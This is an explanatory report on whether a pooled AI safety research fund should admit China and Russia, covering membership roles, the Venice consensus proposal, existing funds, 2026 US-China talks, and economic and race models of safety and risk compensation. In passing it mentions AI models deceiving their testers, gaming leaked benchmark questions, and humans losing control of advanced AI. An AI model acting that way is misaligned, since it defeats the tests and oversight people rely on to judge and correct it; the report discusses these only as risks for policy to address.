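# Whether a pooled AI safety fund should include China and other rival powers

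## What a pooled AI safety fund is and who belongs to today's arrangements

A pooled AI safety fund collects money from several contributors, which can be governments, companies or charitable foundations. One body spends the money under common rules on research into making advanced AI safe. Typical work includes testing what a model can do before release, finding training methods that keep its behaviour within the limits its developer intends, and building tools that let outsiders check a developer's claims.

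The founders of such a fund must decide who may join. A universal fund admits any state that wants to join, including rival powers, meaning states the founders treat as strategic competitors. An allied club admits only states that already trust one another on security. Tiered membership is a compromise in which full members, associates and observers have different rights to money, votes and information.

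### Paying in, voting and receiving grants

A country can take part in a fund by contributing money, voting on how to spend it, or having its researchers receive grants. "Including China" can mean any of these, and the objections depend on which is meant.

China could take part in a pooled fund as a grantee, a contributor or a voting member, and each role raises a different concern. If Western governments set up a fund and gave a grant to a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China would be only a grantee. Critics would object that public money, and perhaps know-how, was going to a competitor. If a Chinese ministry paid in and every grant went to laboratories in Canada, Chinese readers would learn only what the laboratories published, and the worry would be what the ministry expected in return. A vote is more sensitive than either a grant or a contribution, because board members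 shape the research agenda and often read unpublished proposals.

Founders can formally open one role to a country and close another, but the roles are hard to separate in practice. A government that pays a large share will probably ask for a vote, and a parliament that approves the payment will ask how much of it will return to the country as grants. National law may also close a role, whatever the founders prefer.

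### Why China is the main case

China is the rival whose AI developers are close to the frontier. In a November 2023 opinion article, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat at the table*, Horsfall ranked it second only to the United States in AI investment and development. He wrote that China was spending tens of billions of dollars a year and aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) took the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-source reasoning model, as confirmation that Chinese models compete globally. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military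 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Supporters and opponents of inclusion can both cite these facts. If Chinese companies build systems that could cause a catastrophe, much of the danger remains if safety methods never reach those companies. But if the companies are close competitors, anything other countries give away by cooperating goes to the country best able to use it.

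Russia is a different case from China because no Russian company trains models that compete with the American and Chinese leaders. A research fund without Russia would therefore lose little expertise on advanced AI. Russia's influence comes from its nuclear arsenal and armed forces, and diplomacy has reflected this. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders met in China in November 2026 and reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, despite divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade. The year's main talks on AI involved only Washington and Beijing. Admitting Russia would bring the dispute over Ukraine onto a fund's board, with less scientific benefit than admitting China.

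### The Venice proposal

Scientists made the most direct proposal for a fund that includes rival powers. Western and Chinese researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, met in Venice in September 2024 and issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. The statement argues that AI safety is one because a loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It adds that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist and has to be ready before they arrive. It therefore asks states to treat AI safety as a field of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

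Besides research money, the signatories wanted national safety authorities to register models, report incidents to one another and agree on "tripwires", the warning signs that would set off a response. Developers of the most capable models would have to present a safety case, a reasoned and quantitative argument that a system is safe, before putting it into use. The proposed "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" would pay for developing ways to check these claims, along with more basic safety research.

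Verification here means technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or its hardware without exposing secrets. A government might want to confirm that a company reported its test results honestly, or that the safeguards described in a safety case are in place. Later, one state might check another's declaration of a large training run. The signatories listed independent audits, software that keeps tamper-evident records, and mechanisms on AI chips as possible methods.

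The signatories gave two reasons for a broad set of backers. First, researchers who check the claims of developers and states should not depend on any one of them for money, so a wide range of governments and philanthropists should fund the work. Second, everyone else would be suspicious of a verification method that only one side had designed, so international teams should build the methods and try to break them. The signatories observed that globally trusted verification has let states commit to agreements before, despite geopolitical tension.

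Of the arguments for a pooled fund, only the one about trust requires a rival to take part. A dozen friendly governments and a few foundations could free researchers from dependence on any single company without Chinese money. But Chinese experts will want to examine any verification method before China accepts it, and they will probably want to help build it. This is a reason to include Chinese scientists as grantees or collaborators in verification research, but a weaker reason to have China contribute to the whole fund.

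The wording also leaves the form of membership open. The signatories asked for a "series" of funds, which could mean one universal fund or several separate ones with different backers. They did not settle who would vote, what each party would pay, or how to handle safety research that also makes AI more capable. They set an ambitious but vague target for the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

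The statement did not bind any government, and more than two years later the funds it proposed have not been created. Existing funds are much smaller, and their backers come from one side of the geopolitical divide.

### The funds that exist

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest working example of a pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, set it up in October 2023. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, paid into it, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The named backers include no governments or Chinese companies.

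The fund pays for independent research on reducing risks from the most advanced models and on standard ways for third parties to test them. It has made two rounds of grants and will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The Forum's public description includes no nationality rule for grantees, though a particular call for proposals could include one.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first administered the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then. An association of the fund's largest corporate contributors therefore now runs a fund for independent research on their products. The Venice signatories wanted many governments and philanthropists as backers to avoid this kind of dependence.

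The difference in scale is even larger. If the world spends $100 billion a year on AI research and development, a deliberately low figure, one per cent of that would be $1 billion a year. That is about a hundred times the AI Safety Fund's stated minimum size of $10 million over its whole life.

Governments take part directly in the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its launch partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. The project combines public, corporate and philanthropic money, as the Venice group had in mind, but the states involved are close allies.

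### Britain's invitation and the institute network

Serious argument over whether to include China began when Britain was preparing the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there. Trust was low at the time, and Horsfall recalled accusations of espionage in the British parliament and a warning from MI5, the domestic security service, that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people. He conceded that Truss might well be right about compliance but defended the invitation, arguing that nobody can solve a problem of this kind without Chinese agreement. He added that China had regulated AI faster than the United States, the European Union or Britain, with rules on chatbots and synthetic images in July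 2023.

These arguments apply only partly to a fund. Truss's objection to relying on Chinese promises weighs heavily against a treaty limiting what states may build, where a hidden breach could be disastrous. A research fund relies less on promises, because its members can see whether a contributor has paid and can read what a grantee delivers, though not what the grantee holds back. Espionage is a more serious objection to a fund than to a two-day summit, since joint projects can put people from both sides to work on the same material for years. Horsfall explains why China has to accept common rules, but not why it has to share a budget.

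Britain included China in only part of the summit. Chinese officials attended both days, but the hosts did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called at the summit for the global sharing of AI knowledge and for open-source technology. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of frontier AI.

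The network that followed did not include China as a formal member. Its members are AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States launched theirs, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively, around the time of the summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes how the network then formed. In Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their institutes. China did not join them, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments there. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United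 States. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

Observers offered DigiChina several explanations for China's absence from the network. China may simply have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. The reason matters for the design of a fund because a missing institute is easier to remedy than a political objection. China created a counterpart body in February 2025, but the network still had only its original ten members that December, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This is some evidence against the first explanation, though China may never have asked to join.

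The network coordinates research and joint testing but is not a pooled fund. It is the obvious group from which an allied club would recruit.

### China's counterpart body

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, appeared just before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its experts, who have standing at home and abroad, include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

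Singer and colleagues studied the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents, and concluded in June 2025 that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it showed few signs of testing models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. The researchers suspected that the Communist Party backed it largely to have a part in global discussions, and less out of worry about catastrophic risk.

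A fund that included China would therefore have no single obvious partner for all three roles. CnAISDA could fill a board seat, since its function is representation. It is doubtful that it could commit state money, and a contribution would more likely have to come from a ministry. Grants would make more sense for its member institutions, several of which already evaluate models.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the evaluations by CnAISDA's members cover a similarly wide range. Some test whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, much as Western tests do. Others look for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. A fund that paid for "AI safety" without defining it could end up paying for tests of political conformity. CnAISDA's members also include the China Center for Information Industry Development,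 which has little connection to AI. According to Singer and colleagues, its business includes providing testing services for the military industry and turning military-civilian innovations into products. Grants to Tsinghua's computer scientists and to this centre would both count as "funding China", but they carry very different risks.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders, and Caixin Global adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of these countries belongs to the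 institute network.

WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Safety is within its remit, but the offers made at its launch concern access and training. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI with regional blocs such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. These are pledges by China rather than by WAICO. The published accounts of the founding agreement give no budget, scale of dues or safety research programme, so WAICO is not yet a pooled fund.

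WAICO could still change the choices open to other governments, because those without a place in a Western club now have an alternative, and China can offer them membership on its own terms. Linking a Western fund to WAICO would also bring in Russia, a founding member, whereas a bilateral arrangement with China would not.

The United Nations may also create a fund. Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the Shanghai ceremony, said the UN would soon propose a global AI development fund, Caixin Global reported. It would help poorer countries benefit from AI, which is a different task from research on controlling advanced systems.

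### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Relations between the leaders of the United States and China have warmed over the past year. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the first concrete steps on AI. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

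The White House announced the same arrangements but used the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

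Trump's own commitment is unclear. On 29 September, days after Xi left, Trump said he did not want to work with him on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. He said the United States was ahead of China and all other countries, and he wanted it to stay ahead (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His Treasury secretary, Bessent, was more open to cooperation. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but he also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers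 can rent computing power.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added statements of principle. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. Xinhua's report includes the general principle of human control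 but no separate commitment on military use.

None of these published accounts mentions joint money for AI safety research. The September list includes both a $30 billion tariff arrangement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, so it would probably have included a research fund. Officials may have discussed one in private, but neither government has announced one. Their agreements are much closer to the incident reporting in the Venice plan, which requires a telephone line and some shared definitions, than to the research funds, which require a budget. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described comes closest to joint research, but each side can pay for its own part.

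Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

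## Deciding which parts of the work need the rival

Allied governments can do some safety research without China and share the results with everyone. Other work fails if China takes no part, however much the allies spend. Economists analyse this difference by asking how countries' contributions combine.

### How contributions add up

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person supplied. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared that rule with two others. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the efforts of n countries and X the benefit they all share.

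- With summed effort, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, and every contribution helps a little.
- For a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), and the least careful country sets the level for everyone.
- For a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), and only the most successful effort counts.

The economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems in much the same way in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Asteroid defence is a best-shot good because one capable country could protect the whole planet. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because it takes every country. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined effort, and Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, pointed out that Monaco emits too little to matter.

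The rule also affects how tempted countries are to let others do the work. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply best-shot goods most seriously and weakest-link goods least. A country can save its money if it expects someone else to build the asteroid defence, but if it neglects its link in a chain, it loses its own protection along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute one after another under each rule, and the participants' choices strongly confirmed this pattern.

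Pooling money makes sense when countries are tempted to wait for someone else's discovery, but allies can do that without a rival. The encouraging result for weakest-link goods is harder to apply to AI because, while no country gains an edge by keeping polio, one that skimps on AI safety may get a powerful system sooner.

### Discovery, testing, verification and use

Finding a new safety method is close to a best-shot good. If a laboratory in Toronto discovers and publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, nobody in Shanghai has to discover it again. The allies can fund this work without the rival and lose little, provided they would have made the discovery anyway.

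A fund that excluded Chinese researchers might miss important work, since they have made some of the field's best advances before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deep residual nets, a design that greatly advanced deep learning. Kaiming He's team introduced it in 2015 at Microsoft's research laboratory in China. China has also been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

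Suppose the allies have a 50% chance of finding a certain method within ten years, and Chinese teams working separately have a 10% chance. The combined chance is 55%, because the Chinese teams make a difference only in the half of cases where the allies fail. The fund would add even less if those teams would do the work and publish it without a grant. The case for including China would be stronger if its teams had a higher chance of success or the allies were stuck on the problem. Much safety research also consists of many small improvements, where progress depends more on total effort, so China's contribution would grow with the number of researchers it assigned.

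Someone has to design a safety test only once, but running it on an American model doesn't show whether a Chinese model is dangerous. Foreign testers can run it on Chinese models whose weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Foreign testers can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese AI without asking anyone. But they learn it after release, when users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. To test a model before release, or one that a company keeps for internal use, they need the company's consent.

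Verification falls on both sides of the division between discovery, which the allies can do alone, and use, which requires the rival. Engineers need to invent a tamper-evident chip monitor only once, so the engineering is a best-shot good. But both rivals have to trust the monitor, as the Venice signatories argued. The more suspicious government sets the level of trust, so trust is a weakest-link good.

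Cold War rivals dealt with the problem by giving both sides access to the method. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification. The experiment helped later arms control agreements. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. A fund that wants Beijing to accept a verification tool would need to give Chinese engineers similar access, but a tool that a British regulator uses only on British companies does not need Chinese approval.

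Getting developers to use safety methods is the most obvious weakest-link task, though only countries able to build or run dangerous systems count as links. New discoveries alone will not get methods used. Casper and colleagues, whose contributors include people at Alibaba, Huawei and OpenAI, found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They want stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt those methods.

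Membership is only one possible incentive. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The transfer was direct and needed no common budget. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

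The expense or delay a safety method imposes on its users may matter more than who belongs to the fund. Barrett contrasted the successful treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals with the unsuccessful Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and attributed much of the difference to the ozone treaty's trade penalties for countries that stayed out. Anomaly thought this explanation was incomplete, because manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the chemicals while clean energy was expensive. A safety method that adds 1% to the cost of running a model is likely to spread to China with or without a fund, while one that delays a release by six months may not spread even among the members.

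### What a rival's adoption is worth

A simple calculation shows how much leakage a fund could tolerate in return for wider adoption. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Two blocs, the fund's founders and a rival, each have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period. A new method cuts that chance to 4% for any bloc that adopts it. If the two chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

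- 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19% if neither bloc adopts the method;
- 1 − 0.96 × 0.90 = 13.6% if only the founders adopt it;
- 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84% if both adopt it.

The rival's adoption of the method removes 5.76 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the 5.4 points the founders removed by adopting first. Membership in the fund would achieve that full reduction if the rival were certain to adopt the method as a member and certain not to otherwise, but it probably just raises the chance of adoption. If it raises that chance from 40% to 70%, it reduces expected risk by 0.30 × 5.76, or about 1.7 points. If the rival would certainly adopt the method anyway, its membership doesn't reduce risk any further.

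Leakage cancels the benefit if it adds more than 1.7 points to the total risk, which is a fairly small margin. If cooperation spread enough know-how to raise each bloc's own risk by one point, the total would rise by about 1.9 points, and the founders would have done better to keep the rival out.

In general, the value of membership is Δp × (1 − f) × (h − l). Here Δp is how much membership raises the rival's chance of adopting the method, f is the founders' remaining risk, and h and l are the rival's risk without and with the method. The table changes one assumption at a time.

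| Assumption | Value of membership, in percentage points of total risk |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.7 |
| Membership raises the rival's chance of adopting by only 5 points | 0.3 |
| Membership raises it by 60 points | 3.5 |
| The method cuts each bloc's risk only to 8% | 0.6 |
| The rival's risk is 1%, and the method cuts it to 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Both blocs' systems fail for the same underlying reason | 1.8 |
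| Only the first bloc to finish can cause a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to be first | 0.9 |

The decision to include a rival depends mostly on how much membership affects adoption and how large the rival's own risk is. A small change in either can reverse the decision, and people who disagree about inclusion may be assuming different values for them.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Chinese and American developers train similar kinds of model by similar methods, so a hidden flaw in one bloc's systems might well be present in the other's. In the extreme case, a single unknown fact about how hard AI is to control decides both outcomes, and the better-protected bloc fails only if the other does too. Total risk then equals the risk of the less careful bloc, which is 10% if neither adopts the method, still 10% if only the founders do, and 4% if both do. The rival's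 membership reduces total risk by 1.8 points, nearly the same as before, but this is now all the reduction the founders can achieve.

The rival's membership is worth less, however, if the race has only one winner. If the first bloc to finish gains control of the technology, the loser's carelessness cannot do harm, so the rival's adoption matters only in proportion to its chance of winning. Membership is worth 0.9 points if that chance is even and less than 0.4 if it is one in five.

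### When better safety leads to faster racing

The calculation so far assumes that a bloc that adopts the method keeps building the same systems at the same speed. But the bloc might build more dangerous systems instead, just as a driver wearing a seat belt might drive faster. Researchers call this risk compensation. Several have built mathematical models of races in which it or a related effect makes cooperation backfire.

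The best-known race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The number e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

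When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), with complete safety as the upper limit.

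With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Reducing enmity always helps in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, building trust between nations and merging projects to reduce it, all of which a fund that includes China could do.

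Surprisingly, if the same two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster in the paper's model rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay in front. This is a warning about joint tests that reveal how close the competitors are. People sometimes take it as a warning against sharing safety research too, but the paper does not model shared safety methods. A fund could publish a technique for monitoring AI systems without revealing which bloc was ahead.

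Even the warning about capabilities depends on strong assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extended the model to races whose outcome depends partly on luck. In an online summary, they object that Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the more capable side always wins and that only the winner can cause an accident. In their model, when luck matters enough, cutting corners gains a team so little that nobody does it. Revealing capabilities is the most dangerous policy only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and in less decisive races openness is better than secrecy. They also note that leading AI companies have published results on capabilities and still invested in safety, which the original model does not predict.

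*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) deals directly with safety improvements. In its model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at the middle level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also carries a greater danger of a disaster that hurts both states. A state at the highest level can use the technology without danger. Both states prefer losing the race to a shared disaster, though enmity makes losing more painful.

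Making the powerful version safer means each use is less likely to end in disaster, but it also tempts states to use that version when they would otherwise have waited. In one of the researchers' examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up or the leader masters the technology. Below about 17%, both deploy it at once. With the other settings unchanged, a safety improvement that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

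Further improvements below that level do reduce the risk, because both states are already deploying the powerful version and cannot become more reckless. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they are large enough to help substantially. They do not conclude that sharing is generally harmful.

The result on enmity weakens the usual case for excluding a hostile country. States that badly want to win are already willing to take large risks, so a safety improvement is less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to reduce the danger. It is more likely to backfire between moderate competitors, who would otherwise have been patient. Someone who believes that China will race regardless of the danger should therefore worry less that giving it safety methods will backfire.

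There are reasons to doubt that backfire would be common with AI. The game models states deploying weapons and other tools of power, and its sharp reversals occur because there are only a few versions to choose from. The research group Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, thinks a net increase in risk is possible but "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The group explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that the increase requires both a safety gain that works equally at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. Partial compensation is more plausible, with competitors using some or all of the added safety to build more capable systems.

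In the example of the two blocs, if the rival uses half its safety gain to go faster, its risk falls to 7% rather than 4%, and membership is worth 0.9 points instead of 1.7. If it uses the whole gain to go faster, membership is worth nothing. If the method makes the rival so confident that its risk rises to 12%, a 30-point increase in adoption does about 0.6 points of harm, even without leakage.

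*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives some support to both sides. In its model, two competitors choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. Faster safety progress makes a safe pace easier to sustain, because the competitors can move quickly without leaving safety behind. But lowering the chance of disaster at any given gap between capabilities and safety makes racing more attractive. On this account, a fund would do better to speed up the whole field's understanding of safety than to make reckless development slightly less dangerous. Even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to the United States and China.

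Some theorists think that competitors are already racing as fast as they can. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second is so strong that players ignore the common danger, however large it is. Risk compensation could hardly make such a race faster. But these players would also refuse any safety method from a fund that slowed them down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the rewards and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too.

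*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares safety spending with an agreement on speed. In its main scenario, three companies race at full speed and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Making each company devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, lowers the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable lowers it to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as a forecast, and his model covers companies rather than states. If the comparison is even roughly right, a fund's most valuable product might be the verification tools that make a speed limit enforceable, which China would have to help build.

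### Who is behind, and by how much

In some of these models, leakage can reduce the danger, although it is usually counted as a harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares close races with races in which one state is behind. A trailing state with little hope of winning does not bother to cut corners. One that is close enough to win by gambling, and desperate enough to try, can be more dangerous than an equal. Helping that state catch up would reduce the risk, because it could then compete without gambling.

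A little experimental evidence suggests that being behind encourages recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), competing participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Because they were playing a simplified game, the result is better evidence of a common human reaction than of how a government would decide.

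China is the obvious candidate for the capable laggard. Its companies are close enough to the American leaders to hope to overtake them, and Stafford and colleagues would expect a growing rivalry to make that position more dangerous. That doesn't mean a fund should help China catch up. Stafford and colleagues prefer building trust, or persuading both sides not to deploy the riskiest systems, to managing the gap. They also warn that openness can turn a country too weak to compete into one that can. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) analyses a more limited bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. It shows that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side does better by keeping to it. A fund could offer China research on similar terms, though it would need a way to check that China kept its promise.

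Russia has no developer near the frontier, so the analysis differs from China's at almost every step. Russian developers are much less likely than Chinese ones to cause a catastrophe by training an advanced system. If the method cut Russia's risk from 1% to 0.4%, a 30-point rise in its chance of adoption would be worth less than 0.2 points, a tenth of the figure for China. Leakage could easily outweigh that benefit. Leakage to Russia might also do more damage, because a hostile country that is too far behind to compete becomes more dangerous as it gets closer. Stafford and colleagues use Russia as their example of an adversary that might accept extra risk to develop a weapon before the United States, and suggest that its investment in tactical nuclear weapons may reflect a similar willingness to take risks.

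Some risk still comes from within Russia, because anyone there can download and modify a foreign open-weight model. But the developers who release such models have to provide the tools that limit their misuse, so Russia's membership would do little to help. Military AI is the main exception. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues note. If governments wanted to extend that promise to Russia and check that everyone was keeping it, Russian experts would also have to trust how this was checked. A separate project on nuclear command systems could include them without admitting Russia to the rest of the fund.

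## Judging whether a country left out would still use the results

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that Chinese developers would use safety methods they had no part in funding. Chinese researchers pick up published foreign work quickly. Chinese companies are slower to adopt practices that cost money or delay a release, but so are several Western companies that have not been excluded. This evidence weakens a common argument for including China in a pooled fund. People who make it often say that leaving China out would defeat the purpose, because safety research protects people only when developers use it.

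### How methods travel without membership

A Chinese engineer can read a published safety method on the day it appears. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast host's account of visiting Chinese AI safety groups, researchers presenting their work credited Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as inspiration. One large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read American discussion of AI safety and report on it every day. Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a database kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. Singer and colleagues drew a similar lesson from China's counterpart institute, which grew out of ideas that reached China without the help of any formal international body.

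Capabilities have spread the same way. Many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Llama, which the American company Meta had released openly, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Llama saved them a great deal of work, and a safety method that did the same should spread about as easily.

Not every result should be published, though. CAISI, the US government's testing body, keeps its test questions on biological and cyber misuse private. If it published them, they could end up in training data, and a model could then pass the test without being any safer. A good private test is one of the few things a fund could produce that an excluded country couldn't download.

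Foreign regulators and customers also put pressure on Chinese companies. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on the most capable models, and most governments plan to require some form of testing before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. Developers worldwide, including in the United States, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models, according to Stanford HAI, so foreign customers have some influence too.

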